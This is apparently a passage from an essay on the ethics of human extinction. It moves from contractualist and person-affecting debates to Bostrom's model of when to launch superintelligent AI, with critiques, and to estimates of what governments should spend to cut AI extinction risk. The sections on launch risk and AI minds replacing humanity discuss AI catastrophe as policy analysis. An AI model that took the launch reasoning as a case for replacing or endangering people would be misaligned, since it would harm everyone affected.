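Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about why extinction would wrong the living, but they think a contractualist can also give weight to merely possible people. They object that she counts only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. Like Bykvist and the later Parfit, they hold that a happy life can be good for someone even if never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, the last generation chooses between an outcome that is good for later people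 and one that isn't. If later people exist, they are glad to be alive, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this gives those people grounds to reject a principle under which they would never have lived.

They also reject the argument that existence is not an interest. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain only pain. It would be wrong because of the kind of life the child would have, not because of existence as such. If a terrible life can give someone a complaint about being created, we cannot dismiss every complaint about creation by saying that existence comes before interests.

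Finneron-Burns also worries that if every possible person could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, because even a couple's choice to stay up late changes which child they conceive. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims can differ in weight, so a living person's claim to be better off could take priority over a possible person's claim to be created.

Beard and Kaczmarek concede that a contractualist doesn't have to accept their argument. It seems to show that nothing in contractualism forbids counting benefits as well as burdens, but it doesn't identify a victim of voluntary extinction. Bykvist starts from the same idea of a good life but concludes that when nobody is created, nobody goes without the benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek say instead that there are people who do not benefit because they do not exist, which brings back the question of who these people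 are.

Even with these additional claims, contractualists would struggle to account for the scale of the loss. Scanlon compares individuals' objections and does not add them together, so 800 billion people who never exist would have no stronger case than one such person.

### The infertility pill

The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan believes that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and that the people who would never exist are part of the reason. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines his explanation using a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but leaves them infertile. Roberts assigns these levels of well-being:

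| | Everyone takes the pill | Many people refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 10 each | 8 each |
| Later people | Do not exist | 10 each |

Roberts finds it hard to imagine people being better off in a world with no babies, but grants it for the sake of argument. McMahan thinks that taking the pill makes the world worse. The living all gain, so they cannot be the reason it is worse. He concludes that later people must matter for their own sakes, even if they never exist.

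Roberts agrees that the later people matter and that they lose something by never existing. But she points out that McMahan also needs the premise that a loss counts just as much when the person who suffers it never exists. As with childless couples, she counts a loss against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome, so the 10 that each later person loses does not count against taking the pill. Everyone who exists if the pill is taken has the best life available to them. On her view, then, taking the pill does not make the world worse.

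McMahan has two arguments that could supply the missing premise. The first starts from the claim that we have a reason not to create a child who would be miserable. If that child's possible suffering matters, a happy child's possible happiness should matter too. Roberts replies that the cases differ because the miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, while the happy child would lose out only in an outcome where it never exists.

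In McMahan's other argument, we can populate a distant planet where most people will have good lives and a few will have miserable ones. If the misery counts and the happiness doesn't, it seems wrong to settle the planet, a conclusion McMahan and Roberts both find hard to believe. Roberts answers by looking at each possible settler's prospects. If 99 in 100 will have a well-being of 10 and the other will have −10, each one's expected well-being is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. She argues that we may take such a gamble for a child who already exists, so we may also take it for the settlers.

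This explains why settling the planet is permissible, but Roberts accepts that the world is worse with the settlers than with the planet left empty, because a few of them are miserable. Any long human future would also contain some miserable lives. By the same reasoning, a painless voluntary extinction would lead to a better world than survival, although either choice would be permissible. That is a hard conclusion to accept in order to keep the view that we need not create happy people. Roberts also does not try to explain why extinction seems so terrible, since she does not share McMahan's conviction that it is.

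McMahan also faces a difficulty, which Roberts reports that he acknowledges. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe, but if it is strong, we will often have a duty to have children. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) argues that there is a reason to create people who would be well off, but that it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off.

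The weak claims of enough people could still add up to a strong reason. If 1,000 possible people counted as much as one living person, the 800 billion later people from the previous example would count as much as 800 million living ones. But Roberts objects that anyone who combines claims this way must give an exchange rate, and that any rate has an unpleasant consequence. If 20 happy new children were enough, a parent could make up for mistreating one child by having 20 more. Requiring more children doesn't make this much easier to accept.

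### Humanity as something worth keeping

Another approach is to say that extinction would be bad whether or not anyone loses by it. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art might be, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity.

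Someone who loves the Great Barrier Reef wants it to survive, but does not necessarily want as many reefs as possible. Similarly, one can want humanity to survive without thinking that every additional happy person makes the world better. This also helps explain why it is acceptable for one couple to remain childless, though it would be bad if everyone did, since a single couple's decision does not put humanity's survival at risk.

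For Frick, humanity's survival means more than having some members of the species alive. He imagines a world where each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next one is born. The species would continue, but it would lose its traditions, its sense of history and the relationships between parents and children, and with them much of what makes humanity valuable.

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree that humanity has this kind of value, but they object to Frick's reasons for thinking that the good lives themselves add nothing, one of which is Broome's example of the road safety budget. They point out that economists leave out the survivors' descendants whether their lives would be happy or miserable. If economists were following the intuition of neutrality, they would have to count the miserable ones. With 100 descendants, one of them miserable, they would subtract that person's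 suffering and add nothing for the other 99.

Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we leave out descendants because we have so little idea how their lives will go. We do count them when a programme aims to improve later lives, as with research into genetic disease. Frick also says that neutrality fits the common view that nobody has to have children, but Beard and Kaczmarek think this view may rest more on parents' freedom to decide. They accept that neutrality helps to avoid the repugnant conclusion but note that every theory of population has some implication that is hard to accept. These replies weaken Frick's case for neutrality, though someone who rejects neutrality can still accept what he says about humanity's value.

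Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped before some of its long projects were complete. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but relativity and quantum mechanics are only about 100. Knutzen argues that extinction would be bad partly because it would cut off further development of this kind. The projects that matter here are those that make life worth continuing, such as science. Ending hunger may be more urgent, but it is not a reason for humanity to continue, since there would be no hunger after extinction either.

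On both accounts, extinction can be bad even if everyone freely accepts it. But the badness is not proportional to the number of people who would have lived. A population of one billion might sustain humanity, or finish its scientific work, as well as a population of ten billion.

Humanity itself does not seem to be a victim of voluntary extinction. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers use the word in many ways without agreeing on its meaning. If it means all the people who ever live, voluntary extinction leaves none of them worse off, given that nobody suffers. If it means a culture or a species, its end may be a great loss, but a culture has no well-being. Frick's argument may therefore support the claim that extinction is bad, and perhaps that causing it is wrong, but it does not identify a person who bears an external cost.

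### Living people who need successors

Living people can lose by extinction even if they die peacefully in old age. Someone who works on a cancer treatment that will take 80 years to develop needs others to finish it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose account Knutzen summarizes, argues that we generally want the things we value to last. Much of what we value, including our culture and way of life, would end with humanity. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour bringing humanity to an end, so our descendants may face a conflict between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

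These losses fit the ordinary definition of an externality, and they can arise even when every couple chooses freely. For example, an island might have 1,000 adults who would all rather not raise children, though each would pay $1,000 for the island's boatbuilding tradition to continue. Four families would be enough to keep the tradition alive, but a couple would need $200,000 to change their minds. The tradition is worth only $2,000 to each couple, so none of them has children and it dies out. If everyone paid $800, the island could give four couples $200,000 each, and all the adults would be better off. Each couple's decision to remain childless therefore imposes a small cost on their neighbours, and the outcome is inefficient.

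So people can freely bring about an extinction that many of them regret. The case at the start of this section excludes this by stipulating that nobody suffers. But extinction can also cut short someone's project without making them suffer, since the cancer researcher might die believing that others will continue the work. We would therefore also have to assume that nobody has a project that needs successors, or that everyone has willingly given theirs up.

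But each islander's loss is worth $1,000 whether their descendants would have built boats for a century or a million years. Likewise, the cancer researcher needs successors for 80 years, so later generations add little to the researcher's stake in the future. People may also care about humanity's distant future, but a price based on what they would pay measures that concern, not the good later generations would have enjoyed.

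### People who made sacrifices

Some people in the past sacrificed a great deal for later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that extinction, even if everyone alive chose it, would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. They try to satisfy people who think that every wrong needs a victim, without counting merely possible people as victims.

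Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger called Michael donates part of his, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting what he gave. Kaczmarek and Beard think we would wrong our forebears in a similar way by letting humanity end.

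Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what realizing the full benefits of a sacrifice means. She also denies that we would betray anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and we have none with the dead. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they renovate the kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed you.

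Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray your trust, but may have an adequate excuse. You expected them to respond to the reasons your sacrifice gave them, and that expectation doesn't require an agreement. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there doesn't need to be a point at which its benefits are complete. Whether we have an obligation depends on how much more worthwhile we could make the sacrifice, how much we would have to give up, and how well the obligation fits what we are already inclined to do.

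Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes that creating people with good lives benefits them. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that it does, but say the duty to provide this benefit is owed to those who made the sacrifices, and that they assume no duty to provide it for the sake of the people created. They also note that we are grateful to the people who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War, though many of us would never have been born if war had broken out. This suggests that we already think of being alive as a benefit, even when the alternative was never existing.

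The example of Jeff and Michael is persuasive, but most historical sacrifices don't closely resemble it. A soldier who died in 1944 so that the next generation could be free largely achieved that aim, and extinction two centuries later would not undo it. The argument works best for people who had the distant future in mind, such as someone who spent their life on a project that only much later generations could enjoy.

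Kaczmarek and Beard also limit what we owe the dead. They say that people who made sacrifices cannot oblige others to make greater ones, and that our obligations to the past should be broadly consistent with our long-term interests. For people who do not want children, raising them for 20 years might exceed those limits. And if no earlier generation had made any sacrifices, this argument would give no reason to prevent extinction, even if trillions of happy people would otherwise have lived.

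The argument also does not show that extinction makes the dead worse off. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that we can wrong past people by wasting their sacrifices, even though this is not worse for them. If they are right, voluntary extinction could have victims in the moral sense and still have no external cost, because nobody, past or present, would be worse off.

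## Launching a superintelligent AI when only living people count

A voluntary extinction need not make any living person worse off, but launching a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost every mental task, might kill everyone. If the launch succeeded, it might instead give living people centuries of extra life. How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on whether only living people count.

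For over twenty years the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extinction would be so bad because of the enormous number of people who could live later. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves those people out and asks what would be best for people who exist now. This is a presentist form of person-affecting view, a family of views that Thornley criticises in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue for the presentist view as the correct stance, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

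### Forty years against 1,400

The average living person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence could develop treatments for ageing, so that everyone would have the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately. A living person can expect 40 more years if nobody ever launches, and (1 − x) × 1,400 years if somebody launches now. Launching therefore increases life expectancy when

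(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

At a risk of 97 percent, launching gives 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 expected years, slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent. That limit would rise to about 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

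Bostrom concludes that launching superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

The 97 percent figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, his formula makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for the same technology is then 1 − 18/33, or roughly 44 percent.

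### How long to wait

Instead of launching now or never, people could wait, since safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. But some living people would die during the wait. Bostrom models this as a constant 1/40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying each year.

Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk of failure, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent. But each person has only a 97.5 percent chance of surviving the year, so their chance of living to see a successful launch stays at about 80 percent (0.975 × 0.82). The best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the first year of research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, which far outweighs the 2.5 percent chance of dying that year, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

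The general formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly rates of death before and after a successful launch. If t comes out negative, it is best to launch immediately. The table gives Bostrom's results when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each column after the first set of results adds an assumption to the one before it.

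| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3 percent discounting | Life is also twice as good after launch | Extra years also matter less the more one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

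The best wait before launch is longest when safety research reduces risk at an intermediate rate. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no discounting, it is best to launch immediately if research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. If research removes 90 percent a year, the best wait is 1.7 years.

A reader of the paper worried that a government using this model would never launch. If the best delay is three years, and the people alive next year also have 40 years left on average, the best delay next year would seem to be three years again. In the basic model it would be two years, because research would have reduced the risk in the meantime. But Bostrom sees another way a delay could become permanent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait for decades.

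Bostrom also expects research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for the following five. If the system starts with a 20 percent risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If safety tests are also available, the best launch date depends on their results. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

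His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely. But he warns that a badly designed pause could drive development towards less careful companies or countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The old and the young

An average of 40 years hides a conflict between living people. Suppose Ingrid can expect 10 more years and Theo 60, the initial risk is 50 percent, and research removes a tenth of it each year. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for Ingrid and almost 13 years for Theo. Launching on Ingrid's date would cost Theo about 280 years of life expectancy, and launching on Theo's would cost Ingrid about 350. (Since young people seldom die soon, a constant yearly risk of death probably understates how long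 Theo should wait.)

Whoever chooses the launch date therefore imposes an external cost on somebody. The victims are ordinary ones, people who are alive at the time of the decision and would be better off with a different date.

Bostrom notes that many economists give extra weight to people who are badly off. This generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One exception is the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. This view gives priority to the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, and so favours a later launch.

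Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence that anybody would value a thirteenth century of life as much as the first.

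### Adding later generations

Bostrom leaves the impersonal side for future work. The simple choice between launching now and never launching can be extended to later generations, though his paper doesn't do this. Let F be the number of life-years that contingent people would live per person alive now, multiplied by the weight we give contingent people. If each living person would be followed by 100 others who each live for 70 years, F is 7,000 at full weight and 700 at one-tenth weight.

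If nobody launches, the total per living person is 40 + F. If somebody launches, it is (1,400 + F) with probability 1 − x, and nothing otherwise. Launching is better when

(1 − x)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F, which means x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

| F | Example | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Later people have no weight | 97 percent |
| 700 | 100 later people for each living person, at one-tenth weight | 65 percent |
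| 7,000 | 100 later people for each living person, at full weight | 16 percent |
| 12,600 | 180 later people for each living person, at full weight | 10 percent |
| 134,600 | About 1,920 later people for each living person, at full weight | 1 percent |

If we fully counted the hundred quadrillion later lives in Thornley's donor example, the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 640,000. If each of those people counted for only a thousandth as much as a living person, the limit would still be only about 0.16 percent. So giving later people even very little weight changes the result greatly, provided there would be enough of them.

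The formula makes four assumptions:

- A failed launch kills everyone immediately, and nobody who matters morally lives afterwards.
- Contingent people would live the same number of equally good life-years whether humanity launches successfully or never launches.
- Life-years simply add up, without discounting.
- The only options are to launch now and never to launch.

The result depends most on the second assumption. If F is 12,600 without a launch and a successful launch doubles it, perhaps by preventing other disasters, the highest acceptable risk rises from 10 to about 52 percent. If people who live for 1,400 years have fewer children and F falls by a tenth instead, the highest acceptable risk drops to 0.8 percent. Caring about later generations therefore does not necessarily lower the acceptable risk below the level in Bostrom's model.

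A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a similar idea on the timing of a launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and living people will give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. They would then wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

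### Safety before speed

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. It estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

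Bostrom concluded that someone who holds the total view should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly, even though delay is wasteful. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by his reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

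This argument supports delaying the launch but not abandoning it. If humanity can settle other galaxies only with the help of superintelligence, banning it forever would prevent nearly as many lives as extinction would. The second assumption behind the formula for F would then be badly wrong.

The same paper contains the idea Bostrom developed in 2026. He wrote that on a person-affecting view, extinction would take about 40 years from each of roughly six billion people, a disaster comparable in scale to poverty and disease. But if some living people might survive long enough to enjoy an enormously better future, someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before that future arrives. Future people hardly count in this calculation, because different choices would lead to different people being born.

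On an impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk of the launch itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival would accept more.

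For example, suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until a successful launch ends them. As before, the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity would be most likely to survive if it waited about 29 years, until that risk was just under 1 percent. If only the life expectancy of living people counts, the best delay is eight months.

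### Killing 97 percent of people to save the rest

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everybody dies. A reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years would then give an average life expectancy of 42 years, the same as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the first launch an atrocity, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the second is worse, because the first leaves 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

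Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise despite a 97 percent risk, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good. Some people also object to unequal outcomes, and killing part of the population would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else with almost nothing.

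These are reasonable replies to the comparison, but they rely on moral considerations that the model omits. The reader also noted that launching at high risk is still optimal in the more realistic versions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32 percent. Replacing the 97 percent with a smaller number weakens the objection but doesn't answer it.

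### What living people want

The model measures how long people live, and in some versions how well, but many living people also want humanity to continue after them. Like the researcher whose work will take 80 years to complete, they have a stake in what happens after they die. When a critic raised this point in the online discussion, Bostrom answered that it belongs in an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside. That seems mistaken, because a living person's wish for humanity to survive is as much a fact about that person as their wish to grow old.

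Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for their relatives roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might want an earlier one for hers. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to offset it.

Even so, adding this wish may not change the result much. If each living person values humanity's survival as much as 100 more years of their own life, F is 100, and the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97 to 91 percent, because the 1,400 years are still by far the largest term. The highest acceptable risk is lower for someone who cares little about living for centuries. If 1,400 years seem only twice as good to them as 40, it is 50 percent, and valuing humanity's survival as much as 40 years of life lowers it to 33 percent. If the additional years are worth nothing to them and life gets no better, no risk is acceptable.

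In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks most people's preferences are very different from those Bostrom assumes. He expects that if people were asked what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to age 1,000, they would reject even 1 percent and find the question absurd. He thinks it would be dangerously paternalistic to act on the view that these people are confused about their own interests.

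Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself a way to deny it. If readers find the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people might misuse the paper in this way. But philosophers routinely work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and Bostrom says in the paper that he adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one aside. The complaint is more convincing about the surgery analogy, since readers may remember the analogy but forget the assumption behind it.

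Häggström's strongest objection is that a launch would endanger people without their consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation and is the only one who dies if it fails, whereas a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority should agree first. Bostrom told another critic with a similar worry about the analogy that a cost-benefit analysis can inform the decision without settling who should make it.

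In Bostrom's simple model, launching at a 50 percent risk raises everyone's life expectancy, but it can still impose an externality. If even one person would rather keep their 40 years, launching is not a Pareto improvement. A majority vote would not change this, because the minority would still bear a risk it had rejected. Delay has the same problem, since Ingrid might die of a disease that superintelligence would have cured, and she may never have agreed to wait.

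### Possible AI minds

If merely possible humans count, merely possible AI minds may count too. In online debates among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money), one opponent of delaying AI argues that the usual case for delay overlooks this. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end everything of value on Earth, but AIs that replaced humanity might build their own civilization. If they were conscious and had good lives, someone who holds the total view would have to count those lives too. On this argument, people who treat human extinction by AI as the loss of the entire future are favouring their own species.

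The opponent of delay thinks human extinction would be a catastrophe for the people it killed, but not the loss of all future value. We can represent the argument by letting A stand for the weighted life-years that AI minds would live after a failed launch, again divided by the number of people alive now. The highest acceptable risk becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + F − A). If F is 134,600, this is 1 percent when A is zero, 2 percent when A is half of F, and 97 percent again when A equals F. But if the AIs' lives would be as bad as the humans' lives would have been good, A is −134,600 and the highest acceptable risk falls to 0.5 percent.

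Critics reply that nobody has shown that A is close to F. AI systems might not be conscious, and even if they were, they might not care about the things that make human lives worth living. The opponent of delay answers that, without evidence either way, we should not assume an AI civilization would be worth less than a human one. This answer has some force, but uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that the two would be equally valuable. Since A could also be negative, the uncertainty gives us at least as much reason to find out what AI minds would be like before launching as it does to hurry.

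Others see a reason to reject the total view if it implies that killing everyone could be fine as long as the killers' descendants were happy enough. Someone can also value humanity's survival for its own sake, as Frick does. The opponent of delay would call this a preference for one species, but AIs might not continue the traditions and relationships between generations that Frick values.

Bostrom's 2026 model leaves out AI minds because he sets aside the moral status of digital minds as one of the stranger questions. His second, much larger estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, that each second of delay prevents about 10²⁹ lives, includes people simulated on computers. Whether such people could be victims of a decision never to create them is as difficult a question as whether the couple's unconceived child could be a victim, and for the same reason. If the child loses by never existing, so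 does a happy AI mind that nobody builds, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would have an immense number of victims. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts for the model, neither has lost anything.

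## Paying to reduce AI extinction risk with and without future people

Living people may disagree about when to launch a superintelligent AI, but almost all of them would gain from a safer launch. Governments have to decide how much to pay for that safety. In his lecture on human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published in May 2026, Leigh gives several reasons to expect governments to pay too little. One is that the unborn are "unrepresented stakeholders", whose interests affect policy only as far as living people care about them. He counts this as an externality only on the total view.

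### Leigh's condition

The total view is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an externality. Someone who rejects it can still count people who are never born as victims, if they agree with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that never existing can be worse for a person. Supporters of the total view can want governments to spend more while denying that anybody is worse off for never being born.

Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. He points out that people talk about being good ancestors, parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren, and artists imagine others building on their ideas. But these examples mostly concern what living people want. Like the cancer researcher who needs others to finish the work, these people would lose something if humanity ended.

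An extinction could also kill some people who are not yet born. If a system launched in 2030 killed everyone in 2070, many of the victims would be people in their thirties who were born after the launch. As long as the launch had not affected who was born, they would be victims in the same way as the people harmed by Parfit's leaking tank.

Leigh's other explanations for underspending don't depend on future people. If one country makes AI safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay. A company that builds a more capable model keeps much of the profit, while its safety research also helps its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with existing AI products. Many of their harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them.

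### Ten million dollars a life

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much spending would be worthwhile if only living people counted. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. This value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

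By the same reasoning, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk.

To take account of that, Jones models people who give up part of their income for a decade to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of it. The main baseline assumptions are:

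- Without any spending, the risk is 1 percent.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of the risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent.
- A life is worth $10 million today, or about 180 years of average American consumption, and somewhat less in ten years, when people have fewer years left.
- Future generations have no value.

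If people spend k years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ᵏ.

People should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would be worth more to them as consumption. In Jones's baseline, that point is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years, this spending adds up to 1.58 years' worth of GDP and lowers the extinction risk to 0.67 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent and lives worth $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations. (Leigh's lecture gives "above 8 per cent" as Jones's baseline, but that figure is the average across simulations.) In 33.1 percent of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce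 it. For example, Jones finds that it would be best to spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

Giving future people some weight raises these figures. Jones adds one future generation, as large as today's population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has about twice as long to live. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP in the baseline, and from 8.1 to 18.4 percent on average across simulations. The share of simulations in which spending nothing is best falls to 15 percent.

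### Checking the baseline

The baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures spending as a share of income over the whole decade, but measures the value of a life in single years of income. A life therefore counts for ten times as much as it should relative to the spending. The table compares the two ways of doing the calculation. Jones gives the first two figures in the third column, and the rest follow from his equations.

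| Risk without spending | Later generations counted | Best spending per year, Jones's units | Best spending per year, consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1 percent | One, as large as today's population | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 percent | 100, each as large as today's population | 68% | 49% |
| 5 percent | None | 33% | 8.3% |

With consistent units, living people in the baseline have no reason to spend anything for their own sake, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. If we count even one future generation, spending becomes worthwhile. The simulations use the same units as the original baseline, so correcting them would lower their results too. This weakens Jones's claim that we can usually justify spending 1 percent of GDP without valuing future generations.

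The case based on living people alone is much stronger if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But those questions concerned the long run and also covered permanent disempowerment, so the answers are not estimates of the risk of extinction in the next decade.

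The result also depends on how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That is roughly $300 per American, so at $10 million a life, the spending would have to lower everyone's risk by 3 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 1.2 in 100,000. But the assumed effectiveness is a guess, and the first safety measures a government pays for may well be the most effective.

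Other economists question the value Jones places on life. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones has to assume that the cost of extinction equals the sum of the costs of losing each life. Lashkari raises the same issue in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Chevalier estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life. That spending may not reflect what people want, since most Americans support asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may misjudge small risks, and that countries may leave the spending to others.

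Adding up the value of living people's lives seems a reasonable first estimate of what they would lose in an extinction. If they also care about humanity continuing, we can add what that is worth to them. Jones sets aside the philosophical question of whether we should add anything for the people who would never be born.

### What voters would pay for

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that governments should spend more for the sake of the living. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

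1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
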